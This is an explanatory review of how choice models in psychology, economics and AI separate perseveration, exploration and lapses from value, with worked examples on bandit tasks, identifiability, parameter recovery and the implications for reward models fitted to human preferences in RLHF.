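# Separating choice noise and perseveration from values when learning from human choices

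## What stands between a person's values and their choices?

Psychologists, economists and, more recently, developers of AI systems use people's choices as evidence of what they value. This evidence is imperfect because habit, curiosity, inattention and error also affect what a person picks. To separate these influences, researchers write a mathematical model of choice with a term for value and a term for each other influence, fit it to recorded choices, and use the value term to estimate the person's values. The method is common in research on learning and psychiatric illness, and similar models now help to train AI systems.

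In a typical experiment, called a bandit task, a person chooses repeatedly among options that pay uncertain rewards. Suppose a woman plays a version with two options, A and B, for 100 rounds and picks A on 80 of them. She may have found that A pays better. She may also have settled on A early and kept choosing it out of habit, whatever it paid. Or she may not care to weigh the options again every few seconds, and picks A because it comes to mind first. All three explanations fit the count of 80. Only the order of her choices, and how closely they follow the payouts, could help tell them apart.

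### Learning and choosing

In the standard model the person keeps a running estimate, Q, of what each option pays. After each round she revises the estimate for the option she chose:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward she has just received, Q is the reward she expected, and r − Q is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that she adds to Q. With α = 0.5 and Q starting at 0, a win of 10 points raises Q to 5, and a second win raises it to 7.5. A loss of 10 points then gives a prediction error of −17.5, and Q drops to −1.25. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The reward r can also be a subjective rating. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, participants chose which familiar person to imagine,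 and r was how pleasant they then rated the experience.

A second equation turns values into choices. Under the softmax rule a person picks better options more often, but not always:

P(A) = exp(βQ_A) / [exp(βQ_A) + exp(βQ_B)]

The same rule is easier to handle in log-odds form, log[P(A)/P(B)] = β(Q_A − Q_B). The inverse temperature β measures how strongly choices follow value differences. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and at very high β she almost never picks the lower-valued one.

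The size of β is hard to interpret without knowing the units of reward. Wilson and Collins simulate players with β = 5 on machines that pay 0 or 1. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, use β = 0.3 for wins and losses of 10 points. Multiplying each β by the gap between the best and worst payout gives 5 and 6, so the two sets of simulated players are about equally consistent. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, move β from the choice rule into the learning rule, as a sensitivity to reward. This changes only the notation, but it suggests that it will be hard to separate how much someone values a thing from how consistently they choose it.

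### Repetition

Perseveration is the tendency to repeat past choices whatever their outcomes. To model it, researchers add a choice trace, C, a running average of how recently and how often the person chose each option. It has the same shape as the learning rule, with "chosen or not" in place of the reward:

C ← C + τ(1 − C) for the option just chosen

C ← C + τ(0 − C) for the other option

The decay rate τ sets how far back the trace reaches. At τ = 1 only the last choice counts, while at lower values older choices still have some pull. The perseveration weight φ then sets how strongly the trace affects the next choice, and the combined rule is:

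log-odds of A over B = β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B)

A positive φ makes for repetition, a negative one for switching.

The repetition term can outweigh the value term, as it does with the parameter values from one of Sugawara and Katahira's simulations: α = 0.5, β = 0.3, τ = 0.4 and φ = 1.5. The woman picks A three times, winning 10 points the first two times and losing 10 the third. As above, Q_A is now −1.25, and Q_B is still 0 because she has never tried B. The trace for A has climbed from 0.4 to 0.64 to 0.784, and the trace for B is 0. The value term is 0.3 × (−1.25), or −0.375, and the repetition term is 1.5 × 0.784, or 1.176. They add up to 0.80, which gives her a 69% chance of picking A again, even though she currently values it less than B. Without the repetition term, the chance would be 41%.

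Some older models explain repetition through the learning rule alone. They let the value of an option fade while the person leaves it alone, so an option chosen often gains value relative to one chosen rarely. Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013) object in *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation* that one number then represents both perseveration and expected value. They gave 35 students 100 draws from four decks of cards and compared models with and without a separate perseveration term. On a score of misfit that penalises extra parameters, the model with the separate term averaged 212 and its nearest rival 232. It also reproduced the amount of switching, with 61.75 switches per simulated player against about 62 for the students. Models with no mechanism for repetition switched too often, and models with fading values switched too seldom. However, the sample is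 small, and a score with a harsher penalty narrows the lead to about four points. Their perseveration term also changes by different amounts after gains and after losses, so it depends on outcomes, unlike the choice trace.

The word "habit" is ambiguous. Many modellers treat habits as a product of past reward, in which case they belong in Q. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports modelling evidence that people instead form habits through repetition alone, and those habits belong in C.

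A similar term arises when people try to avoid thinking. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) starts from the idea that tailoring each action to the situation takes mental effort. A person who limits that effort will lean towards whatever she does most often overall. The paper's equation adds log[P(A)/P(B)] to the log-odds of A, where P is the overall frequency of each action. For someone who picks A 80% of the time, this adds log 4, about 1.39, which is close to the 1.18 that the choice trace contributed above. In the experiments, 200 people learned which key to press for each picture. They leaned towards their most common keys, and more so under time pressure. Leaning this way saves effort only when the situation changes from round to round. If the woman with two options sees the same pair every time, she has nothing to tailor,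 and picking the better option takes no extra effort.

A pull towards repetition, whatever its source, affects choices most when the options are nearly equal in value. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* attributes this to the shape of the softmax curve, which is steepest at 50%. Adding 1.18 to the log-odds of repeating a choice raises its probability from 50% to 76%, but from 95% only to 98%.

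### Curiosity and inattention

The terms so far leave out directed exploration, which means choosing an option because it is uncertain and trying it would be informative. Modellers represent this curiosity by adding an uncertainty bonus, κ(U_A − U_B), to the log-odds of choosing A. U is the person's uncertainty about what an option pays, which shrinks as she tries it, and κ is how strongly that uncertainty attracts her. After three rounds on A, the woman knows nothing about B. If U_A − U_B is −0.5 and κ is 1, her log-odds fall from 0.80 to 0.30, and her chance of staying with A falls from 69% to 57%.

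Random exploration is variability in choice that serves to sample other options. Wilson and Collins describe the softmax rule as producing "mistakes", or exploration. The rule has no separate term for exploration, so exploration and carelessness both show up as a lower β.

A lapse is a choice made without regard to value, for instance through inattention or a slip of the finger. The usual correction mixes the model's prediction with a coin toss:

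P(A) with lapses = (1 − ε) × P(A) + ε/2

With a lapse rate ε of 0.1, a 99% chance becomes 94%, while a 57% chance barely changes. Lapses should therefore show up where the choice is easy. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* describes this pattern in judgements about sights and sounds, where people make errors at a constant rate even when the evidence is very strong. Leaving lapses out can badly distort the other estimates. If the softmax rule gives an option one chance in a thousand and the person picks it anyway, the easiest way to fit that one choice is to lower β for the whole session.

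Adding a lapse rate to a model does not always improve its predictions. In *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, it made prediction worse by 31 points, less than the standard error of 43, and the researchers dropped it. They had already noted that the lapse rate, ε, and β both aim to capture noise. A fixed lapse rate may also be too crude, since a participant's choices can look random for whole periods, which *Dynamic noise estimation* offers a method for finding. Some errors may also be mistaken for lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* argues that the after-effects of earlier rounds can produce the same errors.

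### Fitting the model to a person

Researchers can't observe α, β or φ directly, so they usually estimate them by maximum likelihood. For each set of parameter values they try, they multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the choices the person made. The best estimate is the set with the highest product. Suppose the woman picks A again on round four. The model gave that choice a probability of 69% with φ = 1.5 and 41% with φ = 0, a ratio of 1.7 in favour of perseveration. One such choice is weak evidence, but ten choices with the same ratio would make the record nearly 200 times as probable under φ = 1.5 as under φ = 0.

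In practice, a computer adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of hundreds of probabilities soon rounds to zero. The search can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wilson and Collins advise running it from many starting points. Zhu and colleagues show that the shape of the problem does not rule out such solutions.

Leaving one parameter out of a choice model can distort the estimates of the others. Wilson and Collins simulated players with a fixed bias towards the left-hand option, over ten blocks of 50 rounds, and fitted the choices with and without a parameter for that bias. Including it greatly improved the estimates of both α and β. Without it, the model treated a systematic preference for one side as noise.

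Maximum likelihood can also produce extreme estimates. If a person picks A on every round, a larger φ always fits slightly better, so the estimate rises to whatever upper limit the researcher has set. A prior prevents this by specifying which parameter values are plausible before the researcher looks at this person's choices. The estimate is then a compromise between the prior and the data. Sugawara and Katahira give φ a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a variance of 5. This prior barely penalises an estimate of 1.5 relative to 0, but an estimate of 10 is preferred to 0 only if it makes the choices some 22,000 times as probable.

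*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* derived its prior from all participants together, which pulls each person's estimates towards the group's. This steadies estimates from short records, but it also makes an unusual person look more ordinary than she is. The prior has little effect when there are plenty of informative choices.

Even a well-estimated parameter describes a person in a particular task. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022), 291 people aged 8 to 30 completed three learning tasks in one session. Decision-noise parameters carried over between tasks to some degree, but learning rates showed no sign of doing so. Only one of the three best-fitting models included a term for choice persistence. It would be rash to treat a φ from one experiment as a measure of how habit-bound someone is in general.

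### What "value" refers to

Researchers use the word "value" for different things, and a method that recovers one may not recover the others. In a bandit task, value is a learned expectation of reward, written as Q in the equations, that starts at zero and changes from round to round. The woman may have no feelings about A beyond what it has paid her. Someone choosing between two familiar chocolate bars has nothing to learn. Her value is a lasting preference that existed before the experiment, and she can also express it by rating the bars or naming a price. AI researchers often want to recover a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every situation or outcome, including ones the person has never met, so that a machine can act on it.

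When researchers try to tell repetition from learning, or exploration from error, "values" means learned expectations. It mostly means the same when they ask whether the model that best predicts choices also best recovers values. Lasting preferences become relevant when researchers compare fitted values with people's own ratings, and reward functions when a machine infers goals from imperfect behaviour or from human judgements of its answers. Choices alone can reveal only so much about values in any of these senses, so the case for collecting other data applies to them all.

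The AI methods use the same equation as well as the same word. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Researchers commonly assume that people choose actions by the softmax rule, with the total reward expected to follow an action in place of Q. AI papers call this Boltzmann rationality and β the rationality parameter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, such as two answers to one question. Developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, to these judgements, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. They typically fit the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the log-odds that a person prefers A to B equal to the score of A minus the score of B. This is the softmax rule for two options, with β absorbed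 into the scale of the scores.

The plain Bradley–Terry model has no choice trace, uncertainty bonus or lapse rate, so anything that consistently moves people's choices in one direction ends up in the scores. Fitting it to many choices made in the woman's position after her third round, 69% of them for A, would score A 0.80 above B, even though her learned value for A at that point is lower than her value for B.

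## What can choices alone reveal, and what can they not?

Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of choosing A over B are β(Q_A − Q_B), so from choice frequencies we can estimate only the product of β and the value difference. A person who picks A 69% of the time has log-odds of 0.8. She may value A 8 units above B and choose with β = 0.1, or value it 0.8 units above B and choose with β = 1. More choices between A and B would make the estimate of the product more precise, but even unlimited data of this kind could not identify β or the value difference separately.

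Adding more options does not reveal the scale or zero point of the values. If every value doubles and β halves, every choice probability stays the same. Adding a constant to every value also leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and AI researchers infer preferences from behaviour over time. According to the survey, both fields share this problem of several reward functions accounting for the same behaviour.

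Money can supply the missing unit. Suppose a shopper picks A over B 69% of the time when they cost the same. The shop then raises the price of A until she picks each half the time. If the increase is €1, she values A €1 more than B, and her β is 0.8 per euro. If the increase is €4, she values A €4 more, and her β is 0.2 per euro. Her choices at equal prices are the same in both cases, so we need her response to the price change to distinguish them.

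Points in a bandit task put values on a common scale only if a point is worth the same to everyone. A participant who doesn't care about points and one who cares but chooses inconsistently will both have a low β. When a group of patients has a lower β than a comparison group, the choices alone don't show whether the patients feel rewards less or act on them less consistently. Response times can help, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

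β may also not measure error at all. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always take the option that is best for them at that moment, and their choices look random because the researcher sees only some of their reasons. With a standard assumption about how the hidden reasons vary, this yields the softmax rule again. On this reading, the shopper who picks B in 31% of cases really prefers B on those occasions, whereas on the error reading she makes a mistake each time. Both readings give the same probabilities, but someone choosing for her would sometimes pick B under the first reading and never under the error reading.

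### Perseveration inside an average

Perseveration also distorts the product β(Q_A − Q_B), written here as d. If a person's values have settled and only her last choice affects the next one (τ = 1 in the choice trace), her log-odds of choosing A are d + φ after choosing A and d − φ after choosing B. With d = 0.5 and φ = 1.5, she picks A 88% of the time after an A and 27% of the time after a B, or 69% of the time over a long session.

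An analyst who ignores the order of the choices sees only the 69% and infers d = 0.81, which is 63% too high. The error grows with φ. The estimate is 0.95 at φ = 3 and approaches 2d, which is 1 here, as φ increases further. This happens because a strongly perseverating person chooses in long runs, and value both lengthens her runs of A and shortens her runs of B by the same factor. If a person tends to switch instead, the analyst underestimates d, inferring only 0.19 at φ = −1.5.

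An analyst who keeps the order of the choices can recover both parameters uniquely, because there are two rates and two unknowns. The rates of 88% and 27% correspond to log-odds of 2.0 and −1.0. Half the sum of these log-odds is d = 0.5, and half their difference is φ = 1.5.

If the person also lapses at an unknown rate ε, there are three unknowns and still only two rates. All of the following combinations produce them:

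| Lapse rate ε | d | φ | A after A | A after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 88% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 1.81 | 88% | 27% |
| 0.20 | 1.19 | 2.51 | 88% | 27% |

As ε approaches 0.24, the d needed to match the two rates grows without limit, so the record fits any preference for A from 0.5 upwards. A longer session would not narrow this range, since each choice depends only on the one before it and the two rates contain all the information in the sequence.

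Observing an easier choice would narrow the range of possible values for d. Suppose the same person also chooses between C and D, where C is far better, and after choosing C she picks it again 98.9% of the time. Half of all lapses land on D, so she can lapse on at most 2.2% of rounds. With ε between 0 and 0.022, d for the original pair must lie between 0.50 and 0.53. This works only if she lapses as often on easy choices as on hard ones, which the choices between A and B cannot test.

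### Differing tastes can look like perseveration

Researchers often pool choices from many people, which can also make their estimate of φ wrong. Suppose half the participants choose A 90% of the time, the other half choose B 90% of the time, and nobody perseverates. Each person repeats the previous choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The pooled data therefore show A and B chosen equally often and a repeat rate of 82%, the same two figures that people who value A and B equally and have φ = 1.5 would produce.

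Economists have long studied this problem in employment records. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed later, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. Under state dependence, unemployment itself changes a person's preferences, prices or constraints, so an otherwise identical person who had never been unemployed would behave differently later. Under heterogeneity, people differ from the start in unmeasured ways that affect their chance of unemployment, and a past spell is only a sign of those differences.

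Heckman illustrates the distinction with urns of red and black balls, in which drawing a red ball stands for experiencing the event. If people own urns with different mixtures and always put the ball back, their past draws predict their future ones, but drawing does not change the urn. If everyone starts with the same urn and each red ball drawn adds more red balls, past draws affect future ones. A researcher cannot distinguish these two cases from counts of events across people, and needs each person's history over time.

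Giving each person their own intercept, a constant in the model that accounts for their general leaning, corrects for stable differences between people. In the example above, someone who favours A picks it 90% of the time whether her last choice was A or B, so her φ is zero once the model includes her own intercept. Yechiam and Ert (2007) say that the practice of fitting each person separately grew out of the view that people are too different to pool.

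Individual intercepts don't remove every difference, though. In another of Heckman's urn schemes, someone swaps some of the balls at random after each draw, whatever the colour drawn. Past draws then predict the near future better than the distant future, although the draws still don't affect the urn. A person's tastes could drift in the same way. Suppose one participant chooses A 90% of the time in the first half of a session and B 90% of the time in the second half. She chooses A 50% of the time overall and repeats her previous choice about 82% of the time. An individual intercept cannot correct for this, and the model again returns φ = 1.5.

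Choices more than one round apart give some evidence about whether values or perseveration produced the repeats. Within either half of that session, her choices two rounds apart also match 82% of the time, and so do her choices ten rounds apart. With equal values and φ = 1.5, choices two rounds apart match 70% of the time, and choices ten rounds apart match 51%. The difference fades if her tastes drift quickly, because fast drift and perseveration both make matches less frequent as the gap grows.

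Heckman applied this reasoning to the employment of married women and found that the unmeasured differences between them did drift over time. Methods that controlled poorly for these differences greatly overstated the effect of past employment on current employment. A real effect remained for women past their childbearing years, but it was weak for younger women. Heckman also shows that in a regression that leaves out personal differences, the overstated effect of past work hides part of the effect of having children. Similarly, an overstated φ in a choice model can hide part of the effect of value.

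State dependence is broader than perseveration. Work experience may raise a woman's wage and so make later work more rewarding, which Heckman also counts as state dependence. Similarly, choosing option A in a bandit task can teach a person that A pays well. Evidence that past choices affect later ones therefore does not show whether they do so through value or through perseveration.

### Rewards, choices and the missing zero

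We can compare the two routes by writing the learning model as a formula for the next choice. The formula is simplest in the version with forgetting, where the value of the unchosen option fades towards zero at the same rate α at which the person learns about the chosen one. Zhu and colleagues show that value is then a weighted sum of past rewards. The most recent reward has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on.

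The choice trace expands in the same way, with τ in place of α. Let r_j be the reward received j rounds ago, and let s_j be +1 if the person chose A in that round and −1 if she chose B. The combined rule becomes:

log-odds of A = Σ_j [αβ(1 − α)^(j−1) r_j + φτ(1 − τ)^(j−1)] s_j

Each past round makes a person more likely to choose the same option again, partly because of the reward it gave and partly regardless of that reward. Adding a constant c to every reward adds the term αβc(1 − α)^(j−1) s_j to the formula, which is exactly the choice-trace term with τ = α and φ = βc. So the constant has the same effect on choices as perseveration.

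This can reverse the apparent sign of a value. The woman from the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, has chosen A three times, winning 10 points twice and then losing 10. Her learned value for A is −1.25. If φ is still 1.5 but τ is now 0.5, equal to α, her log-odds of choosing A again are −0.375 + 1.3125, or 0.94. Suppose a second woman does not perseverate but enjoys playing, so that each round is worth 5 points more to her than the points she receives. The wins then count as 15 and the loss as −5, so her value for A is 3.125, and multiplying by β gives the same 0.94. The two women will choose with the same probabilities however long they play. Yet if B and walking away are each worth 0 to both of them, the second woman would give up points to keep A, while the first would give up points to be rid of it.

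The way researchers code rewards can shift φ for the same reason. Many experiments pay either one unit or nothing. Zhu and colleagues note that some researchers code an unrewarded round as −1 instead of 0, so that it counts as a punishment. This doubles the gap between outcomes, so β halves to keep the same sensitivity to winning. If β was 5 under the original coding, the new coding also lowers the pull of every past choice by as much as a φ of −2.5 would. A model with a free perseveration term and τ = α will then estimate a φ that is 2.5 higher for the same person and choices.

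High expectations can make a person seem prone to switching options. In actor–critic models, a person compares each reward with a single running expectation for the whole task, rather than a separate one for each option, and adds the difference to her preference for the chosen option. As long as that expectation holds steady, this amounts to subtracting the same number from every reward. If the expectation is high, she will tend to switch away from the option she just chose, as if φ were negative.

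The exact equivalence depends on the forgetting. In the standard learning rule, the value of an unchosen option doesn't change, so a constant c added to every reward adds c[1 − (1 − α)^n] to the value of an option after n choices of it. With α = 0.5, that is 97% of c after five choices. Once the person has chosen both options that often, the additions almost cancel out in the value difference, while a choice trace still favours whichever option she chose last. So whether choices can separate a constant liking from perseveration depends on how the value of an option changes while she isn't choosing it, which the researcher also has to infer or assume. The equivalence also makes precise the complaint by Worthy and colleagues that models with fading values use one number for both expected value and perseveration.

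The equivalence also fails if τ and α differ, but the practical gain may be small. The last four choices have weights of 0.40, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.09 at τ = 0.4, and 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06 at τ = 0.5. Changing φ slightly brings the two sets even closer.

The expanded formula is closely related to a statistical method that needs no learning model. Lau and Glimcher (2005), in *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, recorded two monkeys choosing between options whose relative payoffs changed from block to block without a signal. They predicted each choice from a weighted sum of past rewards and past choices:

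log-odds of A = Σ_j (a_j r_j + b_j) s_j + γ

Here a_j is the influence of a reward received j rounds ago, b_j is the influence of the choice made in that round, and γ is a constant bias towards A. Unlike the learning model, the regression doesn't require the weights to shrink by a fixed fraction each round. Lau and Glimcher needed both past rewards and past choices to describe the monkeys' behaviour accurately.

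*Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* has since applied the same regression to people with damage to a region at the front of the brain. Earlier work had suggested that such patients perseverate more and therefore adapt poorly when the better option changes. But a patient might also stay with an option that is no longer rewarding because they failed to learn from the bad outcomes, and a regression without past choices would not separate the two explanations. This regression covers the previous five rounds, so it has eleven coefficients to estimate, compared with four parameters in the learning model with a choice trace.

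The regression also has the problem of the missing zero. Suppose a person's tendency to repeat her last choice has a strength of 2.0 after a reward and 0.5 after no reward. Coding reward and no reward as 1 and 0 gives a reward weight of 1.5 and a choice weight of 0.5, while coding them as 1 and −1 gives weights of 0.75 and 1.25. The choices determine the 2.0 and the 0.5, but the researcher must decide what an unrewarded round is worth to the person before calling any part of them perseveration.

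That decision may not matter for predicting more choices in the same task, but it matters when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the case of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied so little that researchers could not tell from past records alone what a lower one would do, so they estimated what car buyers prefer and predicted the effect from that. If they had mistaken the habit of buying one make for a liking for it, their estimate could have matched every past purchase and still misjudged how much buyers would gain from cheaper cars.

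### Unlimited data and a hundred rounds

A parameter that unlimited data would determine can still be very uncertain in a real experiment. In the worked example with d = 0.5 and φ = 1.5, knowing the two conditional rates exactly would determine both parameters. After 100 rounds, however, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.28. A 95% interval for d would run from roughly −0.04 to 1.04, so the researcher could not be confident that the person prefers A. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 760 rounds.

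Perseveration also makes choices less informative about value, because a person who rarely switches makes few choices in which value could affect the outcome. If φ were 0 in the same example, a researcher who knew this could estimate d from 100 rounds with a standard error of 0.21. At φ = 3, the standard error rises to 0.50, as large as d itself.

Animal experiments can run much longer than human ones, in which people seldom complete even a thousand rounds. Miller, Botvinick and Brody, in *From predictive models to cognitive models*, analysed 1,087,140 choices by 20 rats in a two-option bandit task, an average of about 54,000 per rat. With that many rounds, the standard error in the example would be about 0.01.

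### How a parameter recovery study works

For most models, there is no known formula for the standard error, so researchers measure the uncertainty by simulation. In a parameter recovery study, they choose values for all the parameters and simulate a participant with those values doing the planned task for the planned number of rounds. They then fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values. They repeat this for hundreds of simulated participants, each with different parameter values. If the estimates are far from the true values, the experiment is too short or the task cannot separate the parameters.

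Researchers often summarise the result as the correlation between true and estimated values. A high correlation means the estimates put people in roughly the right order, but every estimate can still be wrong. Suppose simulated people have true values of d between −1 and 1 and all have φ = 1.5, and an analyst fits a model without perseveration to unlimited data. The estimates are about 60% too large: a true value of 0.25 is estimated as 0.41, and a true value of 1.0 as 1.60. The correlation is still above 0.99, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor does not change it. A researcher could use these estimates to rank people by how much they prefer A, but not to measure how much each person prefers it.

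The correlation also depends on how widely the simulated parameters vary. If the standard error of φ is 0.28 for everyone and φ has a standard deviation of 1 across the simulated participants, the correlation is 0.96. If the standard deviation across real participants is only 0.2, the same experiment gives a correlation of 0.58. A wide range in the simulation can therefore make a method look much better at telling people apart than it will be in practice. It is more useful to report the bias and the typical error in the units of the parameter, over a range that real participants are likely to cover.

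Errors in estimating one parameter can also be correlated with errors in estimating another. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that this is especially likely in models that combine a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule, as most of the models here do. They found strong correlations between value-function and choice-rule parameters in well-known models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. In their simulations, these correlations made estimates less accurate and made it harder to detect differences between groups and links between a parameter and an outside measure, which researchers using such models are often trying to find.

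Their risky-choice model, cumulative prospect theory, shows how this happens. In a simplified version, an amount of money x has the value x^a, and a value of a below 1 makes people cautious about gambles. Suppose someone chooses between €40 for certain and a 50% chance of €100. With a = 1 and β = 0.1, the probability of taking the gamble is 73%. With a = 0.9 and β = 0.257, it is also 73%, because lowering a shrinks the value differences and raising β compensates. Other choices can separate the two settings, so the parameters are identifiable, but they are still hard to estimate. With €45 for certain, the probabilities are 62% and 55%, and it would take about 190 such choices for the predictions to differ by two standard errors.

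Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues report that changing the error part of the model reduces the problem, either by letting the parameters vary from choice to choice or by assuming a constant error rate, under which people pick the worse option equally often however large the value difference. Hunt (2020) found something similar for learning models. Parameter recovery was very uncertain in short, simple tasks, because different parameter settings often produce the same sequences of choices. Recovery improved when Hunt replaced the softmax rule with one that picks the highest-valued option except on a fixed share of rounds. However, this improvement was in simulated data, where the simulated players followed the new rule. If real people make more errors when the options are close in value, a model with a constant error rate is wrong, even if its parameter estimates are more precise.

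Recovery studies share this limit whenever the same model generates the choices and fits them. In the example of the woman who perseverates and the woman who enjoys each round, one research team could fit a model that includes a choice trace and sets the bonus for playing to zero. Another could include the bonus and leave out the choice trace. Given enough rounds, both teams could recover their own model's parameters well and still disagree about whether the woman who has just lost 10 points values A above or below B.

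Simulating with one model and fitting another is a harder test. It can expose errors such as the one Sugawara and Katahira describe, in which fitting a model without perseveration produces a spurious difference between learning from good outcomes and learning from bad ones. But it covers only the alternatives a researcher thinks to simulate. Choices alone also cannot determine people's values without some assumption about how people decide. Nor can a recovery study show whether a person's parameters carry over to another task. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins argue in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* that researchers too often assume they do.

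## Can a perseveration term separate repetition from learning?

Adding a perseveration term to a learning model usually improves its fit, because people do repeat their choices. It is harder to show that the term captures only repetition and leaves learning to the value term, which represents a learned expectation of reward. Psychologists have examined this most closely in a dispute over confirmation bias in learning, the tendency to learn more from outcomes that favour one's choice than from outcomes that count against it.

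### A repetition term that depends on outcomes

An early model with separate terms for value and perseveration is the Value-Plus-Perseveration model, which Worthy and colleagues built for the Iowa gambling task, the card task described earlier. Each deck has an expected value E, which the player learns from prediction errors, and a perseveration strength P. When the player draws from a deck, that deck's P shrinks by a constant factor, and the model then adds ε_pos if the draw at least broke even or ε_neg if it lost points. A deck's attraction is a weighted average of its E and P.

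The model has eight free parameters for 100 draws, so it might fit well only because it can follow the noise in each student's record. Simulations partly address this concern. Worthy and colleagues simulated 1,000 players for each competing model, giving each player the parameters estimated for a randomly chosen student. The players with a separate perseveration term came closest to the students both in how often they switched and in which decks they chose, although they drew from the two losing decks slightly too rarely. A term that captured only noise would be unlikely to reproduce these patterns. But the simulated players' parameters were estimated from the same students, so the comparison doesn't show that the model would predict new people's choices.

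Separating the two terms also changed how strongly the loss-aversion parameter, which measures how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain, correlated with success in the task. The correlation was 0.60 in the model with separate terms, 0.31 in a similar model without perseveration, and 0.05 in one with fading values. Many of the loss-aversion estimates were at the limits of the allowed range, but the correlation was still 0.52 when the researchers estimated the parameters with a method that uses data from the whole group. This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because they calculated success from the same draws they used to estimate loss aversion.

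The estimates for the perseveration term averaged 0.01 for ε_pos and −0.31 for ε_neg. For the typical student, the term therefore had almost no effect after a gain and made her less likely to choose the same deck again after a loss, which is closer to a rule of switching after losses than to perseveration. A term that responds to outcomes can't separate learning from repetition that ignores outcomes, which the choice trace can do in principle.

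### Two routes to the same choices

In a model with confirmation bias, a person has two learning rates, α₊ for outcomes better than she expected and α₋ for outcomes worse than she expected. Suppose option A wins or loses 10 points with equal probability, α₊ is 0.5 and α₋ is 0.2. A win followed by a loss takes her value for A from 0 to 5 and then to 2. A loss followed by a win takes it from 0 to −2 and then to 4. In both cases she ends up valuing A above zero, although she has only broken even.

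If she keeps choosing A, its value settles around an average of 10 × (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 4.3. If she has never tried B, its value is still 0, even if its odds are the same. With β = 0.3, a lead of 4.3 points gives her a 78% chance of choosing A again. Some experiments also show people what the other option would have paid. Confirmation bias then makes her learn more from B's bad outcomes than from its good ones, because the bad ones support her choice of A. B's average value falls towards −4.3, which doubles A's lead and raises the chance of repeating A to 93%.

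Perseveration leads to the same persistence without changing any value. The woman from the earlier example learns equally from wins and losses (α = 0.5, β = 0.3) and has a choice trace with τ = 0.4 and φ = 1.5. When she tries A for the first time, a win adds 1.5 to her log-odds of choosing it again, and a loss subtracts 1.5. The choice trace adds 0.6 in either case, so her log-odds are 2.1 after a win and −0.9 after a loss.

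An analyst whose model has no choice trace has to explain both numbers, 2.1 and −0.9, by learning alone. With β = 0.3, learning rates of 0.7 for wins and 0.3 for losses give exactly these values, so the analyst will report a large confirmation bias that the woman does not have.

The two explanations give different predictions once she has chosen A twice:

| Outcomes of two choices of A | Value of A, perseverating woman | Chance of A again | Value of A, biased learner | Chance of A again |
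|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, then win | 7.5 | 96% | 9.1 | 94% |
| Loss, then win | 2.5 | 85% | 6.1 | 86% |
| Win, then loss | −2.5 | 55% | 1.9 | 64% |
| Loss, then loss | −7.5 | 22% | −5.1 | 18% |

After a win and then a loss, the perseverating woman values A below B, which she has never tried, while the biased learner values A above B. Their choice probabilities, 55% and 64%, differ much less than their values do. A person would have to face that exact situation about 130 times before the gap in choices reached two standard errors.

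### Katahira's argument and the combined model

Katahira described this error in general terms in *The statistical structures of reinforcement learning with asymmetric value updates* (2018). According to Sugawara and Katahira's summary, adding a term for only the most recent choice doesn't correct the error, because older choices also influence the current one.

Katahira also proposed a way to detect a real difference without fitting a learning model. In the table, a win rather than a loss on the first choice raises the perseverating woman's log-odds by 1.5, whatever happened on the second choice. For the biased learner, it raises them by 0.9 if the second choice won and by 2.1 if it lost. She learns from wins at a rate of 0.7, so a win on the second choice replaces 70% of her old value, while a loss replaces only 30%. To look for this pattern, a researcher can take the rounds that follow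 two choices of the same option and regress whether the person chooses it again on the last reward, the reward before it and their interaction. A negative interaction indicates confirmation bias.

Sugawara and Katahira then tested a hybrid model with two learning rates and a choice trace. Their simulations showed that leaving out either process distorts the estimate of the other. For example, a model with perseveration but only one learning rate wrongly estimated perseveration (φ) in biased learners who did not perseverate. The hybrid model avoided both errors. In their recovery study, true and estimated parameters correlated at 0.84 to 0.98 when players saw only the outcome of the chosen option, and at 0.75 to 0.95 when they saw both outcomes.

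These correlations come from simulated players who made 960 choices per session, while the participants made 96. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of choices, the lowest correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 would drop to about 0.44 and 0.34 with 96 choices. This estimate is rough, but it shows that we can learn little about a session of 96 rounds from the published correlations.

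When the researchers fitted a model with two learning rates and no perseveration term, the 143 online participants appeared to have a confirmation bias. The bias remained when the researchers added a choice trace that covered only the previous round, but disappeared when the trace also covered earlier rounds (p = 0.59 with one outcome shown and p = 0.36 with both). Katahira's regression showed no sign of the bias either.

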